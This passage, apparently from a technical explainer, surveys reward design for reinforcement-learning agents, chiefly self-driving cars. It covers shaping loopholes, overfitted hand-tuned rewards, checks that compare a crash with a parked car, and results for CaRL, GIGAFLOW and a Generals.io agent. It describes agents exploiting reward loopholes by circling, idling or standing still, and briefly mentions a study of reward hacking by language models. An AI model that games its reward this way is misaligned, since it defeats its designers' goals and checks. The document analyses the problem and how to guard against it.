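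Each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained, 17 laps earn more than the whole trip to the goal. Circling earns only about a third as much per metre as riding straight, but the agent can keep circling.

An agent that rides better no longer has a reason to wait at a green light, but it still has a reason to circle. Without discounting, even a perfect rider would earn more by circling for long enough, so the designer has to change the reward. Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping because the task was hard for the algorithms of the time. About twenty years later, researchers with newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance and reach the target without any shaping, so designers may be able to drop such guidance as algorithms improve.

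### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Knox and colleagues found no such blatant loophole in the published driving rewards. They suspect that the designers had already removed the worst loopholes by repeatedly training an agent, seeing what went wrong and changing the reward. Eight of the research teams they wrote to described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had worked this way. One of them, Huegle's team, chose its lane-change penalty of 0.01 after preliminary experiments.

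A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error risks fitting it to one training set-up. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, so the reward may affect it in ways they never saw. Comparing two algorithms on a tuned reward also favours the one used during tuning. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for guidance that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and when an agent's behaviour teaches the designer something about the goal. For example, a designer who sees a car brake violently may realise that the reward should include passenger comfort.

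In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how much the set-up matters. They reused Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, which can't eat while thirsty, and again measured success by the number of steps it spent without hunger. In this version, each episode lasts 200 steps, and the animal has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

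Agents trained on 5,196 such rewards with different discount factors and learning rates. A reward's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With one reward, the animal was fed for an average of about 47 steps per episode during training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with 0.99.

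Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, and only two of them had the same best reward. That reward was the measure of success itself, which gave 1 for every step on which the animal was fed and 0 otherwise.

### Thirty people design a reward

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water were. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

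To check each participant's reward, Booth and colleagues computed its best policy directly and measured how well the animal ate under it. Any failure therefore came from the reward and the chosen discount factor, not from poor learning. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when the two were as far apart as possible.

Participant 23 submitted one that worked only when the food was close:

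| State of the animal | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

These numbers can make the animal better off never eating, even though each looks reasonable on its own. In the harder layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. On a successful trip, the animal earns 4.5 points on the way there, earns 10 by eating for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, and loses 0.45 on the way back, for a total of about 14 points in 28 steps. Staying by the water earns up to 14 in the same time. The animal gets thirsty before reaching the food on about six trips in ten, so it does better by staying. If the food is three steps away, a successful trip earns about 11 points in 16 steps, compared with 8 for staying.

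During the session, the same participant had pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the animal at the water. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time, while 83% designed their rewards at least partly by ranking the states from best to worst and giving each a matching number. Booth and colleagues consider this ranking the main reason for the invalid rewards. Earlier research had found that non-experts also judge each moment separately when they give rewards to a learning agent. A target-speed rule scores driving in much the same way, one moment at a time.

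Nearly all participants (97%) added guidance, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the plain measure of success. They tried about four rewards each on average, and many kept editing rewards that already worked. To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if, with at least one of the algorithms, a reward that participant had discarded led to at least 4 more fed steps per episode.

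Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted their rewards by this test. In an extreme case, one algorithm kept the animal fed for about 28 steps per episode with a discarded reward and for almost none with the submitted one.

The test counts overfitting leniently, since a typical participant had about three discarded rewards and each had three chances to win. Participants also had an incentive to overfit, because the ten best agents would earn a $10 bonus, and Booth and colleagues would train each agent with the participant's own choice of algorithm and settings. The 53% failure rate is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm, although it comes from one small task and people who had only an hour.

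Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two versions of the reward. The first defines the problem and should stay fixed, while designers can tune the second like any other setting of the algorithm. They can then use the fixed version to judge an agent trained on the tuned one.

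## How can a designer check what a reward teaches?

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training by calculating the total reward for a few imagined car trips and checking whether the resulting ranking matches common sense. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. Four identify definite flaws: unsafe shaping, a ranking of trips that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that an agent can learn. The other four identify warning signs that call for a closer look. When Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published driving rewards, most gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash than to leaving the car parked.

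### Sort the terms and keep two scores

A designer can start by asking whether each term measures a result or gives advice. In the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues, the terms for speed, position and rotation are all advice. The 1-point penalty for ending an episode measures a result when the car hits a pedestrian, but is advice when the car strays two metres from the designer's path. Advice passes this check if it takes a form known to be safe, such as potential-based shaping, or if the designer has a persuasive argument for it. Otherwise, Knox and colleagues recommend removing it, or defining the true reward separately and reporting both returns.

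Knox suggests plotting the shaped return and the true return side by side during training. On the row of eleven cells, an agent trained on the direction bonus could raise its shaped return from 5 to 52 by moving back and forth next to the goal until time runs out. Its true return, measured by the time penalty, would fall from −5 to −100. Someone who saw only the shaped return would think training was going well. If both returns stayed low, the problem would more likely be the learning algorithm.

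When an agent keeps crashing, readers of published papers often can't tell whether it failed to maximise its reward or maximised a bad one, because the papers don't report returns. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only three reported returns, and most compared their agents by other measures.

Some recent tools for automated reward design separate the training reward from the task's success criterion. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model writes reward functions and receives a log of how each term changed during training, along with the success rate. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) also separates the two, and gives every candidate reward the same fixed training budget.

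This comparison is reliable only if the measure of success is accurate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language models that learn from automated grades, and compares deliberately biased grades with those of a "clean" automated judge. To check the judge, two of the paper's authors graded responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they used the same grading criteria as the judge, this agreement shows that the judge applies the criteria much as they do, but not that the criteria describe a good answer.

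### Compare a crash with a parked car

People find it hard to score a drive consistently, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine published rewards, and seven gave the car that crashed the higher return.

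A designer can check the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues by comparing a car that crashes halfway along a route with one that stays parked. If the route is one kilometre long and the first car drives at the desired speed of 30 km/h, it crashes after 60 seconds, or 600 steps. It earns 1 point per step and loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 599. The parked car is 30 km/h below its desired speed, so it earns 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 points per step. If the simulator ends the episode after ten seconds without movement, the parked car gets 25 points. The crash penalty would have to be more than 575 points, instead of 1, for the parked car to score higher.

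These totals leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as an aid to learning and not as part of the task. Including it wouldn't fix the reward, because at the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the crash still scores higher than the parked car (about 100 points versus about 16).

A reward can also fail this comparison while mostly measuring outcomes. The 2017 CARLA reward gives 501 points for the crash and 0 for the parked car, because the crashed car keeps its points for progress. The distance term measures something the designer wants, but the collision penalty is far too small by comparison.

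At least one of the results seems sensitive to assumptions about the parked car. In *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Wang and colleagues reward a car for matching a desired speed that the agent can raise or lower. Knox and colleagues hold the desired speed at 60 km/h. A car that stays parked for the full six minutes then loses about 6,000 points for being too slow and finishes with −3,711, compared with 175 for the crash. If the agent could lower the desired speed to almost zero, it would avoid most of this loss and still get 2,700 points for keeping its distance from other vehicles. It might then finish with around 2,000, well above the 550 for arriving. The reward would still be wrong, but it would encourage the car to stay parked instead of risking a crash.

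### Calculate how much risk the reward allows

Even a reward that ranks the parked car above a certain crash may encourage reckless driving, because real drivers face a chance of crashing. To measure this, the designer finds the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip of 10 km returns +10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. The equation becomes 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. At that point the car completes five trips for every crash. Five full trips cover 50 km, and the trip that ends halfway adds 5, so the reward allows one crash every 55 km. In general:

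kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip

Any car that crashes less often than this gets a higher return by driving than by staying parked. Knox's example is a car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on 10%. Its average return is 9 − 5 = 4, which is better than a parked car's, although a sensible person would leave it parked.

Two of the nine published rewards passed the comparison with a guaranteed crash. One is the unshaped reward for crossing an intersection with a blocked view. The other comes from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai and colleagues, 2019), a paper on driving through crowds. This reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, another 0.1 for accelerating or braking, and 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting something at v metres per second.

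| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrives | Distance per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LeTS-Drive* | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Intersection crossing | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none, crash beats parking |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none, crash beats parking |

The returns are Knox and colleagues' estimates, with one correction. Their appendix gives −516 for the *LeTS-Drive* crash, but the formula gives −2,342, which is consistent with their break-even distance.

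They compare these distances with estimates for human drivers in the United States, based on collisions reported to the police. By these estimates, a sober driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 75,000 km. They multiply that risk by 37 for a drunk driver of the same age, which gives roughly 2,000 km per crash. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even the strictest, *LeTS-Drive*, would favour driving with a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. In the example with 10 km trips, the crash penalty would have to rise from 50 to about 2,000 points to match the drunk teenager's safety, and to about 75,000 to match the sober teenager's.

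Distance per crash is a harsh measure for short tasks. The intersection reward breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash, the same ratio as in the 10 km example. Its distance per crash is 500 times shorter only because a crossing is about 20 metres long, and an intersection is more dangerous than an average 20 metres of road. One of the seven rewards that favour the crash is for the rally game of Jaritz and colleagues, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to that game. But a car that crashes at every sixth intersection is still unacceptable.

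The designer should do this calculation with the rewards the algorithm learns from. Knox warns about clipping, which cuts off rewards outside a set range. Suppose a crash gives −1,000,000, arriving after 10 km gives +1 and parking gives 0. Driving then scores better than parking only if the car crashes less than about once every 10 million kilometres. If the algorithm clips all rewards to between −1 and 1, a crash gives −1 and that distance drops to 15 km.

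### Separate the target from success

A reward for target behaviour looks harmless as long as that behaviour also completes the task. The designer therefore needs a situation where the behaviour no longer completes the task, as happened when the goal on the row of cells moved west.

To check a driving reward, the designer could imagine that a van has broken down in the car's lane, 500 metres before the end of the route. One car stops behind the van and stays there. Another waits for a gap in oncoming traffic, drives around the van and finishes the trip. Most people would prefer the second car's behaviour.

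Under the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues, the waiting car gets the maximum reward for as long as it waits, because its desired speed is zero. The car that goes around the van has to move more than two metres from its path, which ends the episode with a penalty. Under the 2017 CARLA reward, the car that goes around the van gets about 500 points for the rest of the route, while the waiting car gets almost none.

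Designers notice some loopholes only after an agent has found them. For these, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive with the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and estimating the return of both versions. If the original drive has the higher estimated return, the reward probably has a loophole.

The edited drive has to be realistic for the agent. Agents trained on Roach's reward learned to wait at green lights because driving on exposed them to crashes. If the designer's edited version has the car set off and drive perfectly, that version will have a higher return than waiting, and the designer will miss the loophole. The designer should average the return over what tends to happen when this agent sets off, including crashes.

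*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves that two test environments can be enough to determine whether an agent's reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour, by the tester's standards, in every environment with the same states. In the tests, the agent chooses between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and worst states, much as a driver might choose between parking and a risky trip. The proof assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and that the tester knows the correct reward for every state and can build any test environment. Few driving researchers could supply the correct reward.

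### Four warning signs

A reward may also leave out part of what people want. If a driving reward gives points for progress but has no term for comfort, the agent gains nothing by braking gently. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine publications on driving that leave out comfort.

A reward function can also mistakenly count the same result twice. If it has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, a collision that dents the bumper incurs both. Removing the collision penalty would leave injuries unpenalised, and removing the repair penalty would do the same for ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting such overlapping terms until each result counts once.

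Their remaining warnings are against tuning the reward by trial and error and against describing the task incompletely. Of the ten papers they examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

The sizes of the penalties and the length of an episode can decide what the agent should do. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle blocking the road and does better by crashing into it, because the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a collision. In *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019), a car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second it is stationary and 10 points for a collision, so it loses as much by waiting ten seconds as by crashing. Episodes last up to 50 seconds, so a car stuck from the start can lose about 40 fewer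 points by crashing straight away than by waiting. If episodes were limited to five seconds, the same reward would favour waiting.

### Would a strict reward stop the car from moving?

Heavy crash penalties can teach an inexperienced agent not to drive. With +10 for success and −50 for a crash, an agent that crashes on half its trips averages −20 points per trip. It learns, correctly, that it would do better to stay parked, and then it gets no more practice. CarPlanner mostly stood still when trained with collision and off-road penalties alone.

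Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or phase in the crash penalty. If the penalty is only 5 points at first, an agent that crashes on half its trips averages +2.5 and keeps driving. Once it crashes on only one trip in a hundred, it averages 9.4 even with the full penalty of 50. The lower penalty is temporary guidance and doesn't change the true reward. They add that a permanently low penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes but not driving depends on how well the agent currently drives.

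The reply separates what the reward should be from how to train an agent on it, but Knox and colleagues did not test the method. They leave it to future research to show that agents can learn from a reward that passes the checks on shaping, ranking and risk. The penalty might also have to grow a great deal as it is phased in. At 75,000 points, roughly the sober teenager's standard, driving is worthwhile only for an agent that completes more than 7,500 trips per crash.

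### From a few drives to automated checks

Abouelazm and colleagues object that these checks don't scale. A designer can compare a crash with a parked car by hand, but can't check every traffic situation for behaviour that the reward might accidentally encourage. In 2024 they found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards other than the manual one, and called for an automatic one. As a first step, they suggest software that generates dangerous traffic situations to test driving agents. If an agent fails such a test, the designer would still need a way to tell whether the reward was bad or the agent was badly trained, for example by computing the returns of better and worse responses to each situation.

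Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of rankings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which drive in each of many pairs is better, and a program checks whether the reward gives that drive the higher return. Without ties, the score is

(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't require a true reward. Potential-based shaping, a harmless form of guidance, doesn't change the score in tasks without an end, provided the drives have the same distribution of starting states.

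Suppose people rank four options from best to worst: arriving, staying parked, a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, and a certain crash. The reward of +10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked puts the gamble above parking but gets the other five pairs right, so it scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The reward of Toromanoff and colleagues also puts the certain crash above parking, so it scores (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Its score is still positive because every pair counts equally, however serious the mistake. A designer should therefore check which pairs the reward gets wrong as well as the total score.

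The score has helped people in two small studies. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the simulated animal that has to eat and drink. Seeing the score made them 41% more successful at choosing a reward that trained good policies.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 people to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips to define good landings. Five participants saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the second group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the first group. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few participants, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage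 points.

The score saved participants little work. Those who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth version of the score, which a program can maximise directly to learn the reward from the human comparisons.

Having a model make the comparisons also saves labour. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rewards for a racing game. Before training, a filter scores each reward by how well it agrees with earlier comparisons and keeps only the best. The system trains an agent on each remaining reward, and a model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs. The filter uses those judgements in the next round.

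Filtering matters because training takes a lot of time and hardware. A full training run for the game's existing champion-level agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, and the shortened runs in the search are a fifth as long. A person reviews only the best agent of each round. If the video model consistently misjudges some kind of driving, such as unsporting overtaking, the filter will favour rewards with the same error.

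*ENPIRE* (2026) guards against a similar problem by testing rewards on examples labelled by people. In one task, a coding agent writes a program that judges from camera images whether a robot has fastened a zip tie. People record a few minutes of successes and failures, then set targets for the share of reported successes that must be real and the share of real successes the program must catch. The agent can study its errors on these recordings, but it can't train on them or change the scoring. This tests whether the program recognises success, which is easier to label for a zip tie than for a drive through a city.

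A reward that passes a check on existing behaviour may still fail to train a new agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from human preferences, which researchers usually judge by the agent that trained alongside the reward. Some of these rewards failed when used to train a new agent from scratch. The finished reward may misjudge the new agent's clumsy early behaviour, so McKinney and colleagues recommend retraining as part of the evaluation.

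## Do rewards for success work better than rewards for behaviour?

Some of the strongest recent agents learned from rewards for success, but this tends to take more practice than learning from rewards for behaviour. In the most direct comparison in driving, the behaviour reward worked better with small training batches and the success reward worked better with larger ones. Which reward works better also depends on how the surrounding traffic behaves and whether the designer can define success fully enough to include customs such as giving way.

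### A reward for finishing the route

Kendall and colleagues' *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2019) was an early project that rewarded forward speed on empty roads. Jaeger and colleagues' agent, CaRL, learns in traffic. At each step it earns the percentage of the route it completed in that step, reduced by any soft penalties, and it loses 1 point for a collision or for running a red light. Its training routes are 1 km long, so it earns 1 point for every ten metres it drives without a penalty.

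Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles. First, the total reward should be finite. A route is worth 100 points however long the drive takes, which removes the incentive to wait at green lights. Second, the designer should specify what the car has to achieve but not how, so no rule-based planner calculates a target speed or chooses a lane. Third, the best policy under the reward should also be the best under the metric that researchers use to compare agents. CARLA's metric is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A complete drive without infractions gets the maximum of 100 under both the reward and the driving score.

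The last principle covers only perfect drives. CaRL's reward gives 49 points to a car that crashes halfway and 0 to a parked car, so it fails Knox and colleagues' test that a parked car should score higher than one that crashes. The driving score has the same fault, since it gives the crashed car about 33 with a typical penalty factor of 0.65 and the parked car 0. An agent that learns to produce the metric's best drive also learns to accept as much risk as the metric allows.

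Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that a beginner doesn't lose reward by starting to drive. As with Roach's reward, losing future reward deters crashes more than the penalty does. At 30 km/h and with a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is about 8 points for a perfect driver far from its destination. Discounting is also the agent's only reason to hurry, since the undiscounted reward for a route is the same at any legal speed.

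### Behaviour terms that remain

Several of CaRL's soft penalties still score behaviour. The table shows how much of the reward for progress the car keeps in each case.

| Condition | Share of the reward kept |
|---|---|
| On the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | none |
| Away from the centre of the nearest lane | falls from 100% at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | falls from 100% at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
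| On course to hit something within a second | 50%, for the next 500 steps |
| Uncomfortable acceleration, braking or turning | 50% to 92%, for the next 500 steps |

The lane-centre penalty, which doesn't apply inside intersections, is about as strict as Roach's. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 20 centimetres off centre loses 11% of its reward for progress. Under Roach's reward, the same car loses 0.1 out of a possible 1 per step. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty because agents without it learned to drive but ignored the lanes.

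The form of the penalty matters, though. The penalty multiplies the reward for progress, so a car stopped in the exact middle of its lane earns nothing. It also applies to whichever lane is nearest, so the agent can choose its lane.

Suppose again that a van has broken down 500 metres before the end of a 1 km route. A car that spends 40 metres in the oncoming lane to pass it earns nothing for those metres but can still earn up to 46 points for the remaining distance. Waiting behind the van earns nothing, whereas it earned the maximum under the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues.

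### Larger batches reverse the ranking

Jaeger and colleagues used PPO to train agents on Roach's reward and on their own reward. This algorithm improves the policy in small updates, each calculated from a mini-batch of recorded driving steps. A larger mini-batch makes each update less noisy. It also lets researchers collect data from many simulators at once, which makes long training runs practical.

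They tested the agents on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The table gives the average driving score and the standard deviation across five training runs.

| Reward | 256 steps per mini-batch | 1,024 steps per mini-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's target behaviour | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the small mini-batch, route completion alone gave the agent too little guidance, as the designers of detailed rewards had believed, and it scored 13 points lower than with a detailed reward. With the larger mini-batch, the agent trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, which earned it good position and rotation rewards but a poor speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that less noisy updates make it harder for an agent to leave such a habit by chance.

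The agent with Roach's reward may also have needed longer training. If every agent drove for the same 10 million steps, as the paper's settings suggest, the larger mini-batch allowed only a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, it had started to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. However, the agent with the simple reward improved under the same restriction.

Each reward did best in a different column, and the best scores, 38 and 34, are close. With five runs each and standard deviations of 3 and 7, the 4-point gap could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish a large advantage for either reward at its best. Changing other training settings made a bigger difference. Roach's reward scored 22 with Roach's original settings and 34 when Jaeger and colleagues switched to settings commonly used for Atari games. The experiment does show that a ranking of rewards can depend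 on the training set-up, as Booth and colleagues found with their simulated animal.

### Thirty times more driving

The stronger argument for route completion is that it let Jaeger and colleagues scale up. They trained CaRL for 300 million steps, nearly a year of driving, with mini-batches of 16,384 steps. This took a week on eight graphics processors. The driving score rose from 31 to 64, and the share of the route completed rose from 63% to 82%. The score started at 31 instead of 38 mainly because they had given the agent the wider view and drawn the route only inside junctions. They increased the amount of driving and the mini-batch size together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

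CaRL was compared with four other planners on the same routes. The simulator gave all of them exact information about the surroundings, so none had to recognise objects in camera images.

| Planner | Source of its driving | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | Reward for route completion | 64 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 |
| Roach | Reward for target behaviour | 22 |
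| Think2Drive | Reward for target behaviour and distance | 7 |

CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach overstates the effect of the reward, because CaRL was also trained thirty times as much, with a wider view and better training settings. Nobody trained an agent on Roach's reward for 300 million steps. Think2Drive's score is even weaker evidence, because its designers haven't released their code, so Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild it and guess several settings.

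PDM-Lite scored highest, but it had an unfair advantage. It received the type and details of each dangerous situation in advance, and its designers had written special rules for some of them. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nobody could write such rules for every rare situation on real roads. But this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning already drives better than rules in the situations the rules cover.

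PlanT learned from PDM-Lite's driving and scored 11 points below it. CaRL, which learned without demonstrations, did slightly better than PlanT. It also averaged 16.4 km/h, 31% faster than PDM-Lite's 12.5 km/h.

All the tests took place in towns where the agents had trained. They covered only seven types of dangerous situation and used only one algorithm, PPO. PPO learns from sums of rewards over many steps, which may help when feedback is less detailed. Jaeger and colleagues expect that their reward could be harder to use with algorithms that learn mainly from one step to the next.

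### Winning and losing at Generals.io

A strategy game gives a cleaner test of how the amount of training affects the comparison, because success is easy to define. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the area around their own cells. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by having it play against itself. These games lasted about 730 turns on average, and the agent received a reward only at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

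The researchers also trained four agents with added shaping and four without, each on one graphics processor. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 points on the Elo game rating system, which means winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63% of games, and the best unshaped agent was rated higher than two of the four shaped ones.

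The final agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with wins and losses as its only reward. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public server. It also beat the player the community considers the best ever, winning 189 games and losing 67. So hand-designed guidance wasn't necessary for superhuman play, even though the reward came only at the end of each game.

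Straka and colleagues suspect that the advantage of shaping would shrink further with more training, but they didn't train a shaped agent on the full budget. A shaped agent might have become just as strong, or reached the same level sooner. An early lead is valuable to anyone who can train for only a day or two, and potential-based shaping would provide it without changing which policy is best.

The designers did help the final agent by means other than the reward. An untrained agent moving at random on a full-sized map rarely finds the opponent's base, so it has little to learn from. Straka and colleagues started training with the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart. They increased the distance each time the agent could win at least 60% of games against an opponent playing at random, until the bases were 17 to 28 steps apart. The agent then won often enough to learn, without being rewarded for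 any particular way of winning.

CaRL needed less of this kind of help because a driving agent earns reward with its first few metres of progress. Rewarding only arrival would have made the problem much more like the one in Generals.io. Success rewards therefore compare more favourably with behaviour rewards when the designer can measure partial success.

### When standing still is a good strategy

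CaRL's reward needed a change before it worked in nuPlan, the benchmark built from recordings of human driving. A scene in nuPlan lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. After finishing, the car can't make more progress and loses very little by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions.

The nuPlan version of the reward adds a bonus for surviving each step, which supplies 60 of the 100 available points and leaves 40 for route completion. A car that crashes halfway through both the scene and the route gets about 50 points, while a car that stays parked for the full 15 seconds gets 60, provided nothing hits it. This version therefore scores parking above such a crash, whereas the original does the opposite. Driving still earns more than parking on average if the car succeeds on more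 than about 21% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest.

After 500 million training steps, CaRL scored higher than the planners that learned purely by imitation, especially when the other vehicles reacted to it. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored higher than CaRL.

| Planner | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
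| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL with a reward tuned to nuPlan | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The last row complicates the case for a single reward term. Jaeger and colleagues summed separate rewards for progress, keeping clear of collisions, respecting the speed limit and comfort, instead of multiplying progress by soft penalties. They weighted these rewards 5 : 5 : 4 : 2, as nuPlan's own score does. The resulting planner beat both the one trained with the simpler reward and the rule-based planner. But they also doubled the training to a billion steps, so the extra 2.5 points or so may not all come from the reward.

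In preliminary tests, the same kind of reward made agents worse in CARLA. An agent there can start by doing nothing and find that staying still can earn 11 of the 16 parts of the reward, by avoiding collisions, obeying the speed limit and keeping the ride comfortable. In nuPlan, by contrast, the car starts at the human driver's speed, so the agent has to drive from the beginning. Recorded vehicles may also hit a car that stops in their way, because they don't react to it.

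Simulated traffic can also hide a flaw in an outcome reward. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier planner whose reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. If other cars react to the planner, the best policy under this reward is never to move. The planner learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because the other cars replayed recorded movements and would hit it if it stood still.

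### Training against copies of itself

GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system that randomly varies the weights of its reward terms, shows that a reward with many terms can also work in large-scale training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that it trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. A single policy controlled all the cars, but their reward weights differed, which made some cautious and others reckless. The policy was therefore exposed to many driving styles during training.

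GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reacting traffic, about the same as the tuned version of CaRL. Jaeger and colleagues point out that GIGAFLOW needed about a trillion training steps, a thousand times as many as CaRL, though that total includes the steps of every car in a scene. Its simulator was also much faster, so the two systems used a similar amount of computing. Their scores are hard to reconcile with a general claim that trade-offs between reward terms prevent scaling, so the problem Jaeger and colleagues found may be specific to Roach's terms and weights.

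A reward with many terms can also be mostly for progress. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches, which happens about every five seconds at the speed limit. In the same five seconds, perfect lane position, perfect direction and steady movement together earn about 0.026, even with their weights at their highest, so about nine-tenths of a perfect driver's reward is for progress. Under Toromanoff and colleagues' reward, a perfect driver's entire reward was for matching a target speed.

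Using this reward wasn't enough to match GIGAFLOW. On an older set of long CARLA routes, the better of Sisask and colleagues' two agents had a driving score of 23, compared with GIGAFLOW's 92. The two agents' networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had never trained on CARLA's maps. Similar rewards can therefore lead to very different results, so it is risky to credit a system's score to its reward alone.

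Distelzweig and colleagues compared a simple success reward with a more complex one in self-play. The simple reward gave a car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracted points only for collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward added terms for comfort, speed and lane-keeping, and raised the collision and off-road penalties. Both agents trained for 100 billion steps, counted across all cars.

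With the simple reward, the agent caused almost no collisions in traffic controlled by a self-play policy like the one it had trained with. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for following the vehicle ahead, and this didn't improve steadily with more training. The gap was larger for the agent with the complex reward. Neither reward gave the agent information about how unfamiliar drivers would behave. GIGAFLOW addresses that weakness by varying the drivers in the training traffic, which can be done with either kind of reward.

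The simple reward did better in some situations than in others. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the agent trained with it on 1,000 difficult scenes, such as merges and blocked lanes, and on 1,000 chosen at random. Their score is zero if the car fails to reach its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise it depends on comfort, alignment with the lane and distance from the lane centre. The table gives results when the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

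| Planner | Difficult scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
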